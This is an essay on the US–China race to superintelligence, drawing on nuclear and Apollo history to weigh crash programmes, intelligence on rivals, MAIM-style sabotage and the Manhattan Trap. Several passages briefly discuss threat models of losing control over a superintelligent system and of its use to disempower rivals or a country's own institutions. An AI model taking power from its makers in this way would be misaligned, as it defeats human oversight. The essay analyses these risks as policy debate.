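China's published plans focus mainly on using AI throughout the economy. The 2017 plan set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, in fields from science and manufacturing to public services. Neither plan sets a date for superintelligence. This emphasis on adoption fits the strategy of industrial use and open models that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission described in 2026.

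In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called on officials to attach importance to developing AGI while guarding against its risks. The call was one sentence in a meeting summary, which is weak evidence of a crash programme, but it shows that China's leaders had heard of AGI and didn't dismiss it.

Spending is harder to interpret. In January 2025, state investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan. The atomic bomb and Moon landing programmes each took 0.4% of US GDP at their peak, and the same share of China's GDP would be about 540 billion yuan in a single year. But local governments and state-owned firms also pay for data centres, and the same data centre can serve a factory or train an advanced model.

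Estimates of the distance between American and Chinese models depend on the measure. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into a single index, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four months to fourteen. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 used a website on which people choose between two anonymous answers. On that measure, the best American model's advantage shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Ordinary users may not notice a difference that shows up clearly on hard mathematics or programming, so the two results can both be right. (Both figures also predate the models of mid-2026.)

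Neither measure is strong evidence of intentions. A Chinese company seven months behind may be trying hard to overtake, or it may have decided that copying is cheaper than leading. A shortage of advanced chips could also keep it behind however hard it tried. Washington can use the gap to judge how soon a Chinese sprint might become dangerous, but not whether one has begun.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China has not joined a race to superintelligence. They see nothing there like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they don't think China is obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence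 and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors may sincerely believe it, but much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which Rendall and colleagues compare with earlier groups that had inside information, stood to gain from competition, and exaggerated foreign threats.

They also point out that the United States hasn't consistently behaved like a country in a race. It has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. This is a fair point about American policy but weaker evidence about China, and a government can be in a race and still give in to a company that wants to sell chips.

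Public silence is weak evidence that a rival is not racing, because a government with a secret programme would also say nothing. The Manhattan Project employed roughly 485,000 people over its lifetime, according to a historian's estimate cited by Popp and colleagues, yet German intelligence apparently had no idea of its scale. The Soviet Union denied for two decades that it had tried to land on the Moon.

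Chinese companies have been much more open about their ambitions than their government. The founder of DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, has said that his company's goal is AGI. Alibaba had already committed to spending at least 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years when its chief executive described superintelligence as the ultimate aim in September 2025. Such statements also attract investors and staff, so they do not prove that there is a national plan. But the Chinese government has great power over these companies. If it decided to launch a crash programme, it could start with their researchers, models and data centres, and might need only months to organise them.

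China's leaders may also change their minds. Many governments still find superintelligence hard to take seriously, but better models could make it seem much less like science fiction. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and accept that China may feel compelled to race if the idea takes hold. The Soviet Union made a similar assumption about the United States after President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. Soviet officials assumed that the Americans would cheat, which was part of the reason they built the largest such programme in history.

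Public evidence suggests that China is a strong competitor that could start racing to superintelligence but probably has not yet. This weakens the claim that the United States must cut corners now because China is already racing. But an American programme would take years, so what matters is whether China would start racing before it finished, as the Soviet Union had by the time Apollo reached the Moon.

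### Telling the possibilities apart

Satellites largely resolved the missile gap because ICBM sites look distinctive from above. They reveal less about AI. They can find data centres and help analysts estimate their electricity use, but a data centre training a frontier model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are often inaccurate.

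A crash programme would probably show in how the government allocates scarce resources. It might take chips from several companies for one training run, give one project priority over factories and other state programmes, or move leading researchers to a closed site. Each has an innocent explanation, such as a merger or a concern about theft, so analysts would want to see several at once. A rise in AI spending alone would be much weaker evidence, because the adoption plans also require a great deal of computing power.

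Scientific publications can also help show whether a rival is racing. During the war German journals carried about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays, many of them by the physicists a bomb project would have needed most. Popp and colleagues describe how Rudolf Peierls, a physicist working on the British project, followed this literature in the early years of the war and concluded that Germany had no crash programme. In 1942, by contrast, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing and guessed that the United States was working on a bomb. If Chinese laboratories that now publish papers and release open models suddenly stopped doing so, the change would deserve attention, although a company may also stop publishing to protect its profits.

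Evidence of this kind can mislead. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director at Los Alamos, read a German paper that suggested its authors were far behind, and warned that they might be feigning ignorance. Finding no sign of a programme is stronger evidence when the search was likely to detect one. Suppose analysts think there is a 50% chance that a rival has a secret crash programme. If they had an 80% chance of detecting one and see no sign of it, the probability falls to about 17%. If they had only a 20% chance, it falls to about 44%. The Army's analysts were right in 1960 to treat the failure to find missile sites as evidence, but it became much stronger evidence once satellites had covered more of the country.

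A rival that is merely reacting is the hardest to identify, because that requires knowing what it would do if the United States behaved differently. If Chinese programmes repeatedly speed up after American announcements, China is probably responding to them, whereas a sprint that began before any American one would suggest an independent decision. Records of private discussions among Chinese leaders would be better evidence, but they are among the hardest things for an intelligence service to get.

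Even good intelligence is useful only if it can change the decision. Groves would not rule out a German bomb until every report suggesting one had been explained, and new reports kept arriving while the war lasted. A government that begins a crash programme on an uncertain estimate could instead decide at the start which findings would make it slow down, and put someone outside the programme in charge of looking for them.

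## What being first is worth and how long a lead lasts

Even when a rival is certainly racing, a government should take large risks only if coming second is much worse than coming first. How much worse depends on the prize, which may be prestige, a temporary military edge or a decisive strategic advantage.

Prestige was the main prize in the race to the Moon. In November 1962 Kennedy told the head of NASA that he was "not that interested in space" and that the point was to get there ahead of the Russians. Ten months later he proposed at the United Nations that the two countries go to the Moon together. A Soviet landing would have embarrassed the United States without making it less able to defend itself.

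A temporary military edge lasts until the rival copies the technology or finds a way to counter it. A decisive strategic advantage is much rarer because it must leave rivals unable to recover. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", where AI gives one state the upper hand in everything short of nuclear war, from a "strategic monopoly", where even a rival's nuclear weapons no longer protect it. People who argue for urgency usually assume the winner would gain something like a strategic monopoly. They often cite the atomic bomb, which only the United States had for four years.

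### The American nuclear monopoly

American forecasts of how long the atomic monopoly would last ranged from about three years to 20. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the bomb project for Roosevelt, told Stimson that any country with good scientific and technical resources could catch up in three or four years. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years. He believed that the United States and Britain had secured most of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but the Soviets found enough in Germany, Czechoslovakia and their own territory. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised American analysts, who had expected it around 1953.

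Espionage shortened the monopoly by less than people often suppose. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Soviet physicists had a better design of their own, which they tested in 1951, but their political leaders wanted one that was known to work. The historian David Holloway estimates that the spies saved the Soviet programme one or two years. On that estimate, the monopoly would have lasted five or six years with perfect American security, far short of Groves's estimate of 20.

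Some of the most useful information was public. Hiroshima proved to every government that a bomb was possible, and an official American report published that August described the production methods that had worked. Stolen drawings were little help with the slowest part of the Soviet effort, which was mining uranium and building reactors and factories.

The United States also found its atomic monopoly difficult to exploit. It had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. It kept them in pieces, a team of 39 needed more than two days to assemble one, and only about 30 aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of senior officers assessed the plan for an atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities. They thought the offensive might kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from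 advancing into Western Europe.

The bomb did not make diplomacy easier either. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped it would make the Soviets more accommodating at a conference in London in September 1945, but the Soviet foreign minister joked about it and the meeting ended without agreement. Over the next three years the Soviet Union brought most of Eastern Europe under communist rule and blockaded West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although none of them could carry an atomic bomb. The blockade continued for another ten months, until it was clear that an airlift could keep the city supplied.

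The monopoly did have some value. It helped force Japan's surrender (historians dispute how much), reassured Western Europe, and may have discouraged Stalin from shooting down the aircraft supplying Berlin. Supporters of racing can object that this record shows only how a fairly restrained government behaved with a few dozen bombs. Stalin might have used a monopoly more ruthlessly, so keeping it from him was worth something even if the United States did little with its own. This is a good objection, but it supports preventing a rival's monopoly, which a country can do by coming a close second.

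### How an AI lead could grow

A leader in AI could use its systems to do AI research, whereas owning an atomic bomb did not help anyone invent the next weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, distinguish today's practice, in which AI assists human researchers, from fully autonomous AI research and development, which they call an "intelligence recursion". They quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote that this could turn a temporary lead "into a durable advantage".

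If AI speeds up research, the leader's advantage in capability can grow even while its lead in time stays the same. Suppose two countries are following the same path six months apart, and research becomes ten times faster once AI does all of it. In the six months before the follower reaches that point, the leader makes five years of progress at the old rate. The follower will later cover the same ground at the same speed, so the lead is still six months. But at any given moment, the two countries' systems now differ by as much as systems built five years apart used to. If research only doubles in speed, perhaps because experiments need scarce chips, the difference is one year of progress at the old rate.

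The leader would therefore have about six months to do something irreversible with its advantage, such as disarming the follower or crippling its research. If it did not, the follower would get the same systems six months later. A growing gap in capability makes a short lead more dangerous but does not by itself make it last longer.

Critics doubt that the gap would grow so much. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, whose objections Hendrycks and Khoja summarise, point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart. The present gap is weak evidence of what would happen after research was automated, because ordinary research produced it. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, makes a more general objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He predicts that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and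 at different times in different fields. Biology and strategic decision-making may be too complicated for more intelligence to produce proportionate gains, and a discovery still has to pass testing before anyone can manufacture it.

Neither side has much direct evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja cite AI companies' plans to automate research, but a plan doesn't show that the method will work. Mazarr's gradual path is a judgement about a technology that does not yet exist. Rendall and colleagues think the heavy use of AI coding agents may be the beginning of a self-reinforcing cycle, but people using better tools could also make steady progress without one.

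A thief could close even a very large gap. The Soviets still had to build reactors after receiving Fuchs's drawings, whereas a stolen model needs only chips to run on. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that security could ever be perfect, since spies can bribe or blackmail people as well as break into computers. Strict precautions, such as cutting a laboratory off from outside networks and monitoring its staff, may also drive away good researchers, and concentrating the work in a few secure places makes it easier to attack.

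Imitation is slower than theft but harder to prevent. A competitor can study a model that is on sale and train its own model on that model's answers. A leader could give imitators less to work with by keeping its best systems private, but it would lose sales. How long a lead lasts depends partly on how many sales the leader is willing to give up to protect it.

### From a better model to a stronger army

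James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist, argues in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that having the best AI doesn't guarantee having the best army. Even if an AI system worked out how to make swarms of drones fight extremely well, someone would still have to build the factories, and the armed forces would have to make thousands of decisions about training, supply and command. The people involved in those decisions want different things and have information they don't share. A more capable AI may improve the plan without removing these obstacles, though it might reduce them if it also ran the factories.

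Fearon's main argument is that nuclear weapons give even a much stronger opponent reason not to invade. Before 1945 a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, but a nuclear state can destroy them while losing the war. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. The economic growth that AI might bring would not change this, because it would not protect the richer country's own cities. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk.

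To escape this situation, the leader in AI would need either to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used or to build a nearly perfect defence. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores at almost the same moment. Suppose a country has 200 warheads and an attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attack destroys all 200 only about 13% of the time, and on average two survive. Nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, so the attacker could not be confident of even 99%. The defender could add decoys, or hide weapons inside the attacker's country in case missile defences became very good.

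The chances might not be independent, because a cyberattack on the command system could stop every warhead at once. This is probably the most plausible way for superintelligence to defeat nuclear deterrence. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, allows that superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" of this sort. Fearon replies that countries already partly isolate these systems from outside networks and could isolate them more strictly. He also expects the damage to be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up with an invasion or a physical attack. He admits he isn't sure what anyone could do if AI could control the minds of generals or leaders.

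Rendall and colleagues object that something can be hard to imagine and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. People reasoning about how a superintelligence might disarm them could be like gorillas reasoning about how people might defeat them. That is a reason not to put the probability of disarmament near zero, but it doesn't help estimate that probability. Fearon's argument also applies only to countries whose nuclear forces could survive an attack. A large lead in AI could be decisive against most of the world but not against China or Russia.

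### Spending a lead on safety

A lead could also allow time for safety work, which is partly why Aschenbrenner wanted one. As Rendall and colleagues point out, he also hoped that Washington could use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

Hurrying now to slow down later could be sensible, even if the country gains its lead partly by skipping safety work. A month spent studying a nearly superintelligent system may teach researchers more than a month spent on a much weaker one, and the stronger system could do some of the work. But if early shortcuts commit the country to a bad design, the extra months at the end may not be enough to replace it.

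To slow down safely, a leading government has to know how large its lead is. In July 1949, an American government that trusted its analysts might have planned a two-year pause and expected to finish it well ahead of the Soviets, but it would have lost its lead within weeks. Estimates of the American lead in AI vary by more than a factor of three, and an undetected theft could nearly eliminate the lead, whatever its size. A careful government would plan for the low end of the range, which leaves much less time for slowing down than the average estimate would.

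A government with a lead also has to be willing to use the time, which may be hard for officials who have spent years being told that every month counts. It could make a pause more likely by deciding in advance which test results would trigger one and how long it would last. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the willingness exists, because they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

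Negotiating from strength is not certain to work. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority and to give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. The American monopoly on the bomb had given the Soviets a strong reason to want their own before accepting any limits.

### Sabotage and attack

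A rival that fears losing may attack the leader's programme instead of trying to catch up. Hendrycks and colleagues think this danger already exists, and they expect states to disable any AI project that seems close to giving a rival a strategic monopoly. They propose turning that expectation into a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Interference could begin with covert tampering that spoils a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres. They oppose a Manhattan Project for AI because it would invite these attacks.

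Nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts first to stop a rival from finishing its AI project. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, MAIM can therefore work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. They argue that AI projects are easy targets because data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few vulnerable firms.

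Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible. He thinks neither China nor the United States could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He and those who find the threat credible may be picturing different attacks, because delaying one training run requires hitting far fewer targets than destroying a national industry. But if each delay were short, the attacker would have to strike repeatedly, and the victim would learn from each attack how to protect itself better.

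Mazarr also worries that a state would not know when to attack, because no clear threshold separates an ordinary research programme from an intolerable one and intelligence about the other side's progress would be poor. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work with vague limits, and that an intelligence recursion is a definite enough activity to forbid. They expect most recursions to take months or years, which would give rivals time to respond. Their argument therefore holds only in a fairly narrow range of cases, where a recursion is fast enough to leave rivals behind but slow enough for them to notice and stop it.

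Mazarr and two RAND colleagues also object that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well continue and hope the rival doesn't attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful. A state expecting sabotage would have to spend money on defences rather than research, and might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack.

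The main disagreement about stability is over those defences. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities, on the grounds that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja think heavy hardening could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if hardening made projects very resistant to cyberattack and sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

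Past cases suggest that governments are readier to attack the nuclear programmes of weak countries than those of strong ones. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. But the United States did not attack the Soviet programme while it was the only country with nuclear weapons, and in 1964 it considered attacking China's and decided not to. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over AI work that looked harmless. They think the danger would rise sharply if one side's AI was visibly improving itself. Open attack therefore seems unlikely early in a race and much more likely near the end, while espionage and quiet sabotage are plausible throughout.

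### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence attractive also make it self-defeating, a problem they call the Manhattan Trap. They work out what follows if one accepts these assumptions, without trying to show that the assumptions are true.

1. Racing makes sense if the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and if governments understand this and put their own survival first.
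2. A rival that understands it will see an American project as a threat to its survival, so it has reason to steal the results or to attack before the project is finished.
3. If the United States avoids that, it still has to control a system that is by assumption stronger than any army. To outrun every competitor, the system would probably have to improve very quickly, which leaves less time to learn how to control it.
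4. If control succeeds, the few people in charge of the system could overpower Congress, the courts and the rest of the armed forces, so a race to protect democracy might end it.
5. Informed governments should therefore prefer mutual restraint to a race, provided that each can be reasonably sure the other is holding back.

The second step contains a dilemma about secrecy. Spies who get in would let the rival keep up and erase the lead, but keeping them out gives the rival a stronger reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see three ways out, each with a problem. The rival might not have realised what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing and the United States has no need to. The United States might hide its progress, which is difficult when the project needs enormous data centres. Or the rival might think it could still win, in which case the race is too close for anyone to spare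 months for safety. That last case is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because a lead large enough to allow those months may also be large enough to provoke an attack.

Suppose, in the numerical example, that hurrying also brings a 5% chance of a war as bad as the other disasters. The hurried programme's total risk rises from 10% to 14.5%, and hurrying is the better choice only if k is below about 1.1, instead of 2.5. In a shorter version of their argument, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), Katzke and Futerman note that Kennedy put the chance of nuclear escalation in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even.

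A government might accept the argument that racing is dangerous and still think losing would be worse. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a think-tank analysis, examines the premise that China would expect "near-total" disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power. An American who expected the same from a Chinese victory might accept quite a high risk of war or of autocracy at home. The argument's third step is also less certain than the rest. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, and claim only that their assumptions make it more likely and more serious.

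Governments may also disagree about whether superintelligence would be decisive. If American leaders were convinced that it would be and Chinese leaders were sceptical, the United States would face little risk of attack until the Chinese leaders changed their minds. Their scepticism would be a poor basis for a programme lasting several years, since the programme's success would be the most likely reason for them to abandon it.

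Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, suggests building a superintelligence that would refuse to help its own country disempower others. Rivals would have much less to fear if they could verify this. If the system also refused orders to disempower people at home, that would ease the worry about a coup. Refusing to disempower other countries would also remove most of the military benefit that was supposed to justify the race.

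Someone could try to avoid the trap by claiming only that a decisive advantage is possible, with a probability of perhaps 10%. That claim is more believable and gives a rival less reason to attack. It does little to change the odds of winning relative to those of losing control, because a system too weak to defeat armies is also less likely to take power from its makers. In the other 90% of cases, being first would bring only a temporary lead, and the country would have accepted the ordinary problems of haste, such as faulty systems and wasted money, to get it.

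## How crash programmes save time, and when they do not

A crash programme helps only if it brings the date forward. Nobody can observe when the technology would have arrived otherwise, so the best evidence is a comparison between countries. The United States tested an atomic bomb 34 months after General Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. Britain decided to build its own in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952, almost six years later, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew that a bomb was possible. The comparison suggests that priority and wealth together saved years, but it can't separate their effects, because Britain was also much poorer.

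Part of the time saved came from trying several approaches at once and overlapping stages of work. The rest came from priority access to scarce materials and staff, a single chief who could decide quickly, and a willingness to waste money.

### Several routes to a bomb

In the spring of 1942, American scientists knew of five plausible ways to make the explosive for an atomic bomb. They could separate the rare isotope uranium-235 from ordinary uranium with centrifuges, porous barriers (gaseous diffusion) or magnets (electromagnetic separation). Or they could make a new element, plutonium, in a reactor containing graphite or heavy water. James Conant thought backing all five might cost $500 million, but nobody could tell which would be ready first, and in May he and his colleagues recommended all of them.

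The Manhattan Project dropped the centrifuge in November 1942. By mid-1944 the two big uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were both in trouble, and General Groves ordered a third to use thermal diffusion, a method the project had passed over but the Navy had continued to develop. The new plant was partly running within three months. It raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.7% to nearly 0.9%, the gaseous diffusion plant raised it further, and the electromagnetic plant finished the enrichment. In the economists' case for parallel development, the routes are substitutes, so one success is enough and the other attempts are insurance. At Oak Ridge no single route would have produced enough enriched uranium by the summer of 1945, but several partly successful ones used in sequence did.

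Los Alamos had a more conventional backup plan. Its scientists originally planned to set off a plutonium bomb by firing one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. In the spring and summer of 1944, Emilio Segrè's group tested the first samples from a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, which gave off far more stray neutrons than earlier samples made in cyclotrons. With that many neutrons, a plutonium gun would have blown itself apart before the pieces had fully joined, so the laboratory abandoned the design on 17 July.

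The alternative was implosion, in which explosives arranged around a ball of plutonium squeeze it inward. Seth Neddermeyer had led a small group working on this since 1943, though many colleagues doubted it would work. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion within weeks, and the first implosion bomb exploded in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, almost exactly a year after the laboratory gave up on the plutonium gun. If nobody had started on implosion earlier, the plutonium plants at Hanford, in Washington state, might have had no bomb to supply before the war ended. The plants cost about $390 million, roughly a fifth of the project's budget.

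### Building before the results are in

DuPont, the chemical company that built Hanford, started on the first full-size reactor there before the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge had run. The pilot was still useful, because it produced the plutonium samples that exposed the problem with the gun design. Building both at once meant that Hanford didn't have to wait for the pilot, and Los Alamos still got the warning in time.

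Concurrency went less smoothly with uranium. Contractors began building the gaseous diffusion plant before anyone had made a satisfactory barrier for it. In January 1944 Groves switched to a different barrier, and a factory in Illinois that had been preparing to make the old one had to tear out its equipment and start again. The plant produced no enriched uranium until early 1945. At the electromagnetic plant, the first magnets short-circuited soon after operators switched them on, and the Army sent them back to Milwaukee for repair. Neither failure ended the work, probably because both programmes had money for the rework and other routes to fall back on.

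Hanford's first reactor had a more dangerous flaw. The reactor started up in late September 1944, and within a day or so its power began to fall for no obvious reason. The physicists worked out that the reaction was producing xenon-135, a gas that absorbs the neutrons the reaction needs to keep going. More uranium fuel could overcome the effect, but only if the reactor had room for it.

DuPont's caution had left room for more fuel. The physicists in Chicago designed a reactor with 1,500 fuel channels arranged in a rough circle. DuPont's engineers filled in the corners to make 2,004, partly because the physicist John Wheeler had warned that some product of the reaction might absorb neutrons. Several of the Chicago physicists thought such caution wasted time in the middle of a war. With the extra channels, the reactor was running again by the end of December. With only 1,500, it would probably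 have needed rebuilding, as would the two others already under construction to the same design.

Spare capacity can therefore make concurrency safer. Overlapping stages of work saves time when flaws are unlikely or quick to fix. The extra channels did not make a flaw less likely, but they cut the rework from what might have been a year or more to about three months. Adding them took time and money at the outset, so a manager who measured progress by how soon the reactor was finished would have left them out.

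### Priority, command and waste

Groves obtained AAA, the highest priority rating in the wartime economy, within days of his appointment, after threatening to tell the president that the War Production Board was refusing to cooperate. There still wasn't enough copper for the electromagnetic plant's magnets, so the project borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury for the coils.

A priority rating moves a project up the queue but does not increase supply, so it stops working when too many other projects have one. In 1941 and 1942, Washington issued so many high ratings that they no longer guaranteed delivery. The DX rating that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted for AGI suppliers would have the same limits. It would move chips and transformers from other buyers to the project, but factories would take years to make many more of them.

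Having one person in command mattered for a similar reason. In his first week Groves bought 1,250 tons of uranium ore stored in a New York warehouse and approved the purchase of the Oak Ridge site. Both decisions had been waiting for someone to make them. He reported to a committee of three, and most of Congress did not know what it was paying for. A single chief saves the weeks that an organisation otherwise spends seeking agreement. He also makes mistakes that nobody corrects, and Groves made large ones about the German and Soviet programmes.

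The Manhattan Project tolerated a lot of waste to save time. Its electromagnetic plant cost about $478 million, and the Army shut most of it down in September 1945, less than two years after it started operating, because gaseous diffusion enriched uranium more cheaply. The plant was a bad investment by ordinary standards, but without it the Hiroshima bomb could not have been ready in August 1945.

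### Apollo

NASA's share of federal spending rose from under 1% in 1961 to a peak of about 4.4% in 1966. From April 1962, Apollo had a DX rating, the government's highest procurement priority. By most accounts, NASA's staff estimated that a landing would cost $10–12 billion, and NASA's head, James Webb, told Congress $20 billion to allow for overruns. The final cost was about $25 billion.

Despite its large budget, NASA spent more than a year arguing about how to get to the Moon. One plan was to fly there directly on a rocket even bigger than the Saturn V. Another was to launch the spacecraft in parts on two rockets and join them in orbit around the Earth. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley centre, championed a third, in which the main ship would stay in orbit around the Moon while a small, light lander went down and came back. This needed only one Saturn V, but if the lander failed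 to rejoin the ship, its crew would die because they would be too far from Earth to be rescued.

Houbolt bypassed his superiors in November 1961. Wernher von Braun, whose own centre had favoured rendezvous in Earth orbit, endorsed lunar rendezvous in June 1962 because he thought it had the best chance of meeting the deadline. NASA announced the choice in July, but Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, kept objecting until the autumn. The dispute took about 14 of the 103 months between Kennedy's speech and the end of the decade. It was probably worth the time, since a bigger rocket might well have missed the deadline. Meanwhile, work continued on the engines and launch facilities that every plan needed.

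NASA saved time on the Saturn V by testing all three stages together. Von Braun's team preferred to fly a new rocket one stage at a time, with dummy stages on top. In late 1963 George Mueller, the new head of human spaceflight, ordered "all-up" testing, which meant flying every stage live on the first launch.

Suppose engineers are testing a three-stage rocket and fix any faulty stage after it fails once. Testing one stage at a time takes three flights plus one for every faulty stage. All-up testing, with every stage live from the first flight, takes one plus the same number of extra flights, so it saves two flights however unreliable the rocket is. However, a first-stage failure then destroys two expensive upper stages instead of two dummies.

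The first Saturn V flew almost perfectly in November 1967. The second, in April 1968, shook violently, lost two engines and failed to restart its third stage. The third rocket carried three astronauts around the Moon that December. Von Braun later said that a landing in 1969 would have been impossible without Mueller's decision to cut the number of test flights. That decision depended on moving much of the testing to the ground, where every stage was test-fired before it flew. The builders of the Soviet N1 did not do this with their first stage.

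### Where money and priority failed

The United States spent about $1 billion and 15 years trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber that could stay in the air for days. In 1956 engineers in Idaho ran a jet engine on heat from a reactor. A converted bomber also carried a small reactor on test flights, but it flew on ordinary engines. In March 1961 Kennedy cancelled the programme, telling Congress that a militarily useful aircraft was still a remote prospect.

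The main obstacle to a nuclear-powered bomber was weight. The crew needed heavy shielding from the reactor, the shielding required a bigger aircraft, and the bigger aircraft needed a more powerful reactor, which had to run hotter than available materials could stand for long. More money could fund more experiments, but it couldn't remove the need for heavy shielding. Officials also kept changing their minds about whether they wanted a useful bomber or just any nuclear-powered flight as soon as possible. (In December 1958 the magazine *Aviation Week* wrongly reported that the Soviets were already flying such an aircraft.) The programme never had overriding priority for long, and its supporters could argue that stop-start funding killed it. Steady funding would have helped, but probably not enough, since long-range missiles were making the bomber less useful every year.

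The Navy's nuclear submarine is a good comparison because it drew on the same science in the same years. Hyman Rickover, who ran the programme for the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, also used concurrency. Shipbuilders laid the keel of the *Nautilus* in June 1952, nine months before the prototype of its reactor first ran. The submarine put to sea under nuclear power in January 1955. A submarine can carry heavy shielding, so Rickover's engineers were hurrying through a problem they broadly knew how to solve.

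The F-35 fighter shows that concurrency can go wrong even outside a crash programme. The Pentagon approved the first production aircraft in 2007, a few months after the first test aircraft had flown. Frank Kendall later called this early start "acquisition malpractice" while he was the Pentagon's acting head of weapons buying. Testers found cracks in structural parts and a landing hook that failed to catch the cable on an aircraft carrier. In 2013 GAO put the expected cost of fixing aircraft already built or on order at about $1.7 billion. The 2001 plan called for the first squadrons to be ready between 2010 and 2012, but they became ready between 2015 and 2019.

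Concurrency was only part of the trouble. The Air Force, the Navy and the Marine Corps wanted three versions of the aircraft, one of which had to land vertically, and eight other countries were partners. With so many customers, a change that suited one could cause a problem for the others.

### What the statistics show

The evidence that concurrency reliably raises costs is less clear in larger samples than the F-35 alone suggests. Glass found a weak link between concurrency and cost growth, but in only 14 programmes. Chance alone would produce a link at least that strong about one time in five, so the finding is little evidence against concurrency.

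Birchler, Christle and Groo (2011) examined 28 Pentagon programmes in *Cost Implications of Design/Build Concurrency*. They measured concurrency as the share of development money authorised in the same years as production money, and found that it did not predict cost growth. If anything, costs grew more in programmes with very little overlap than in those with greater overlap.

Overlapping development and production could still do harm despite these null results. Sensible managers overlap the two more when they understand the design, which would hide the harm to programmes whose designs are poorly understood. A programme may also have little overlap because it is in trouble, with production repeatedly delayed while development continues.

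The data on technological maturity are clearer. In 2006 GAO reported that weapons programmes which entered development with mature technologies had exceeded their first full estimates of development cost by about 5% on average, compared with about 35% for those with immature technologies. Ambitious weapons tend to use immature technologies and may overrun for other reasons too, but the gap is large, and it fits the contrast between the submarine and the aircraft.

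### Is AI ready for a crash programme?

The Manhattan Project and Apollo had three advantages that the nuclear aircraft and the F-35 partly or wholly lacked. Scientists understood the problem well enough to turn most of it into engineering, everyone would recognise success, and one customer could settle arguments about what to build. Four cases can't prove that these advantages are necessary, and it is easier to tell afterwards whether the science was understood well enough. In 1942, for example, nobody knew how reactor-made plutonium would behave. Checking for the three advantages is still a reasonable test of an AI programme.

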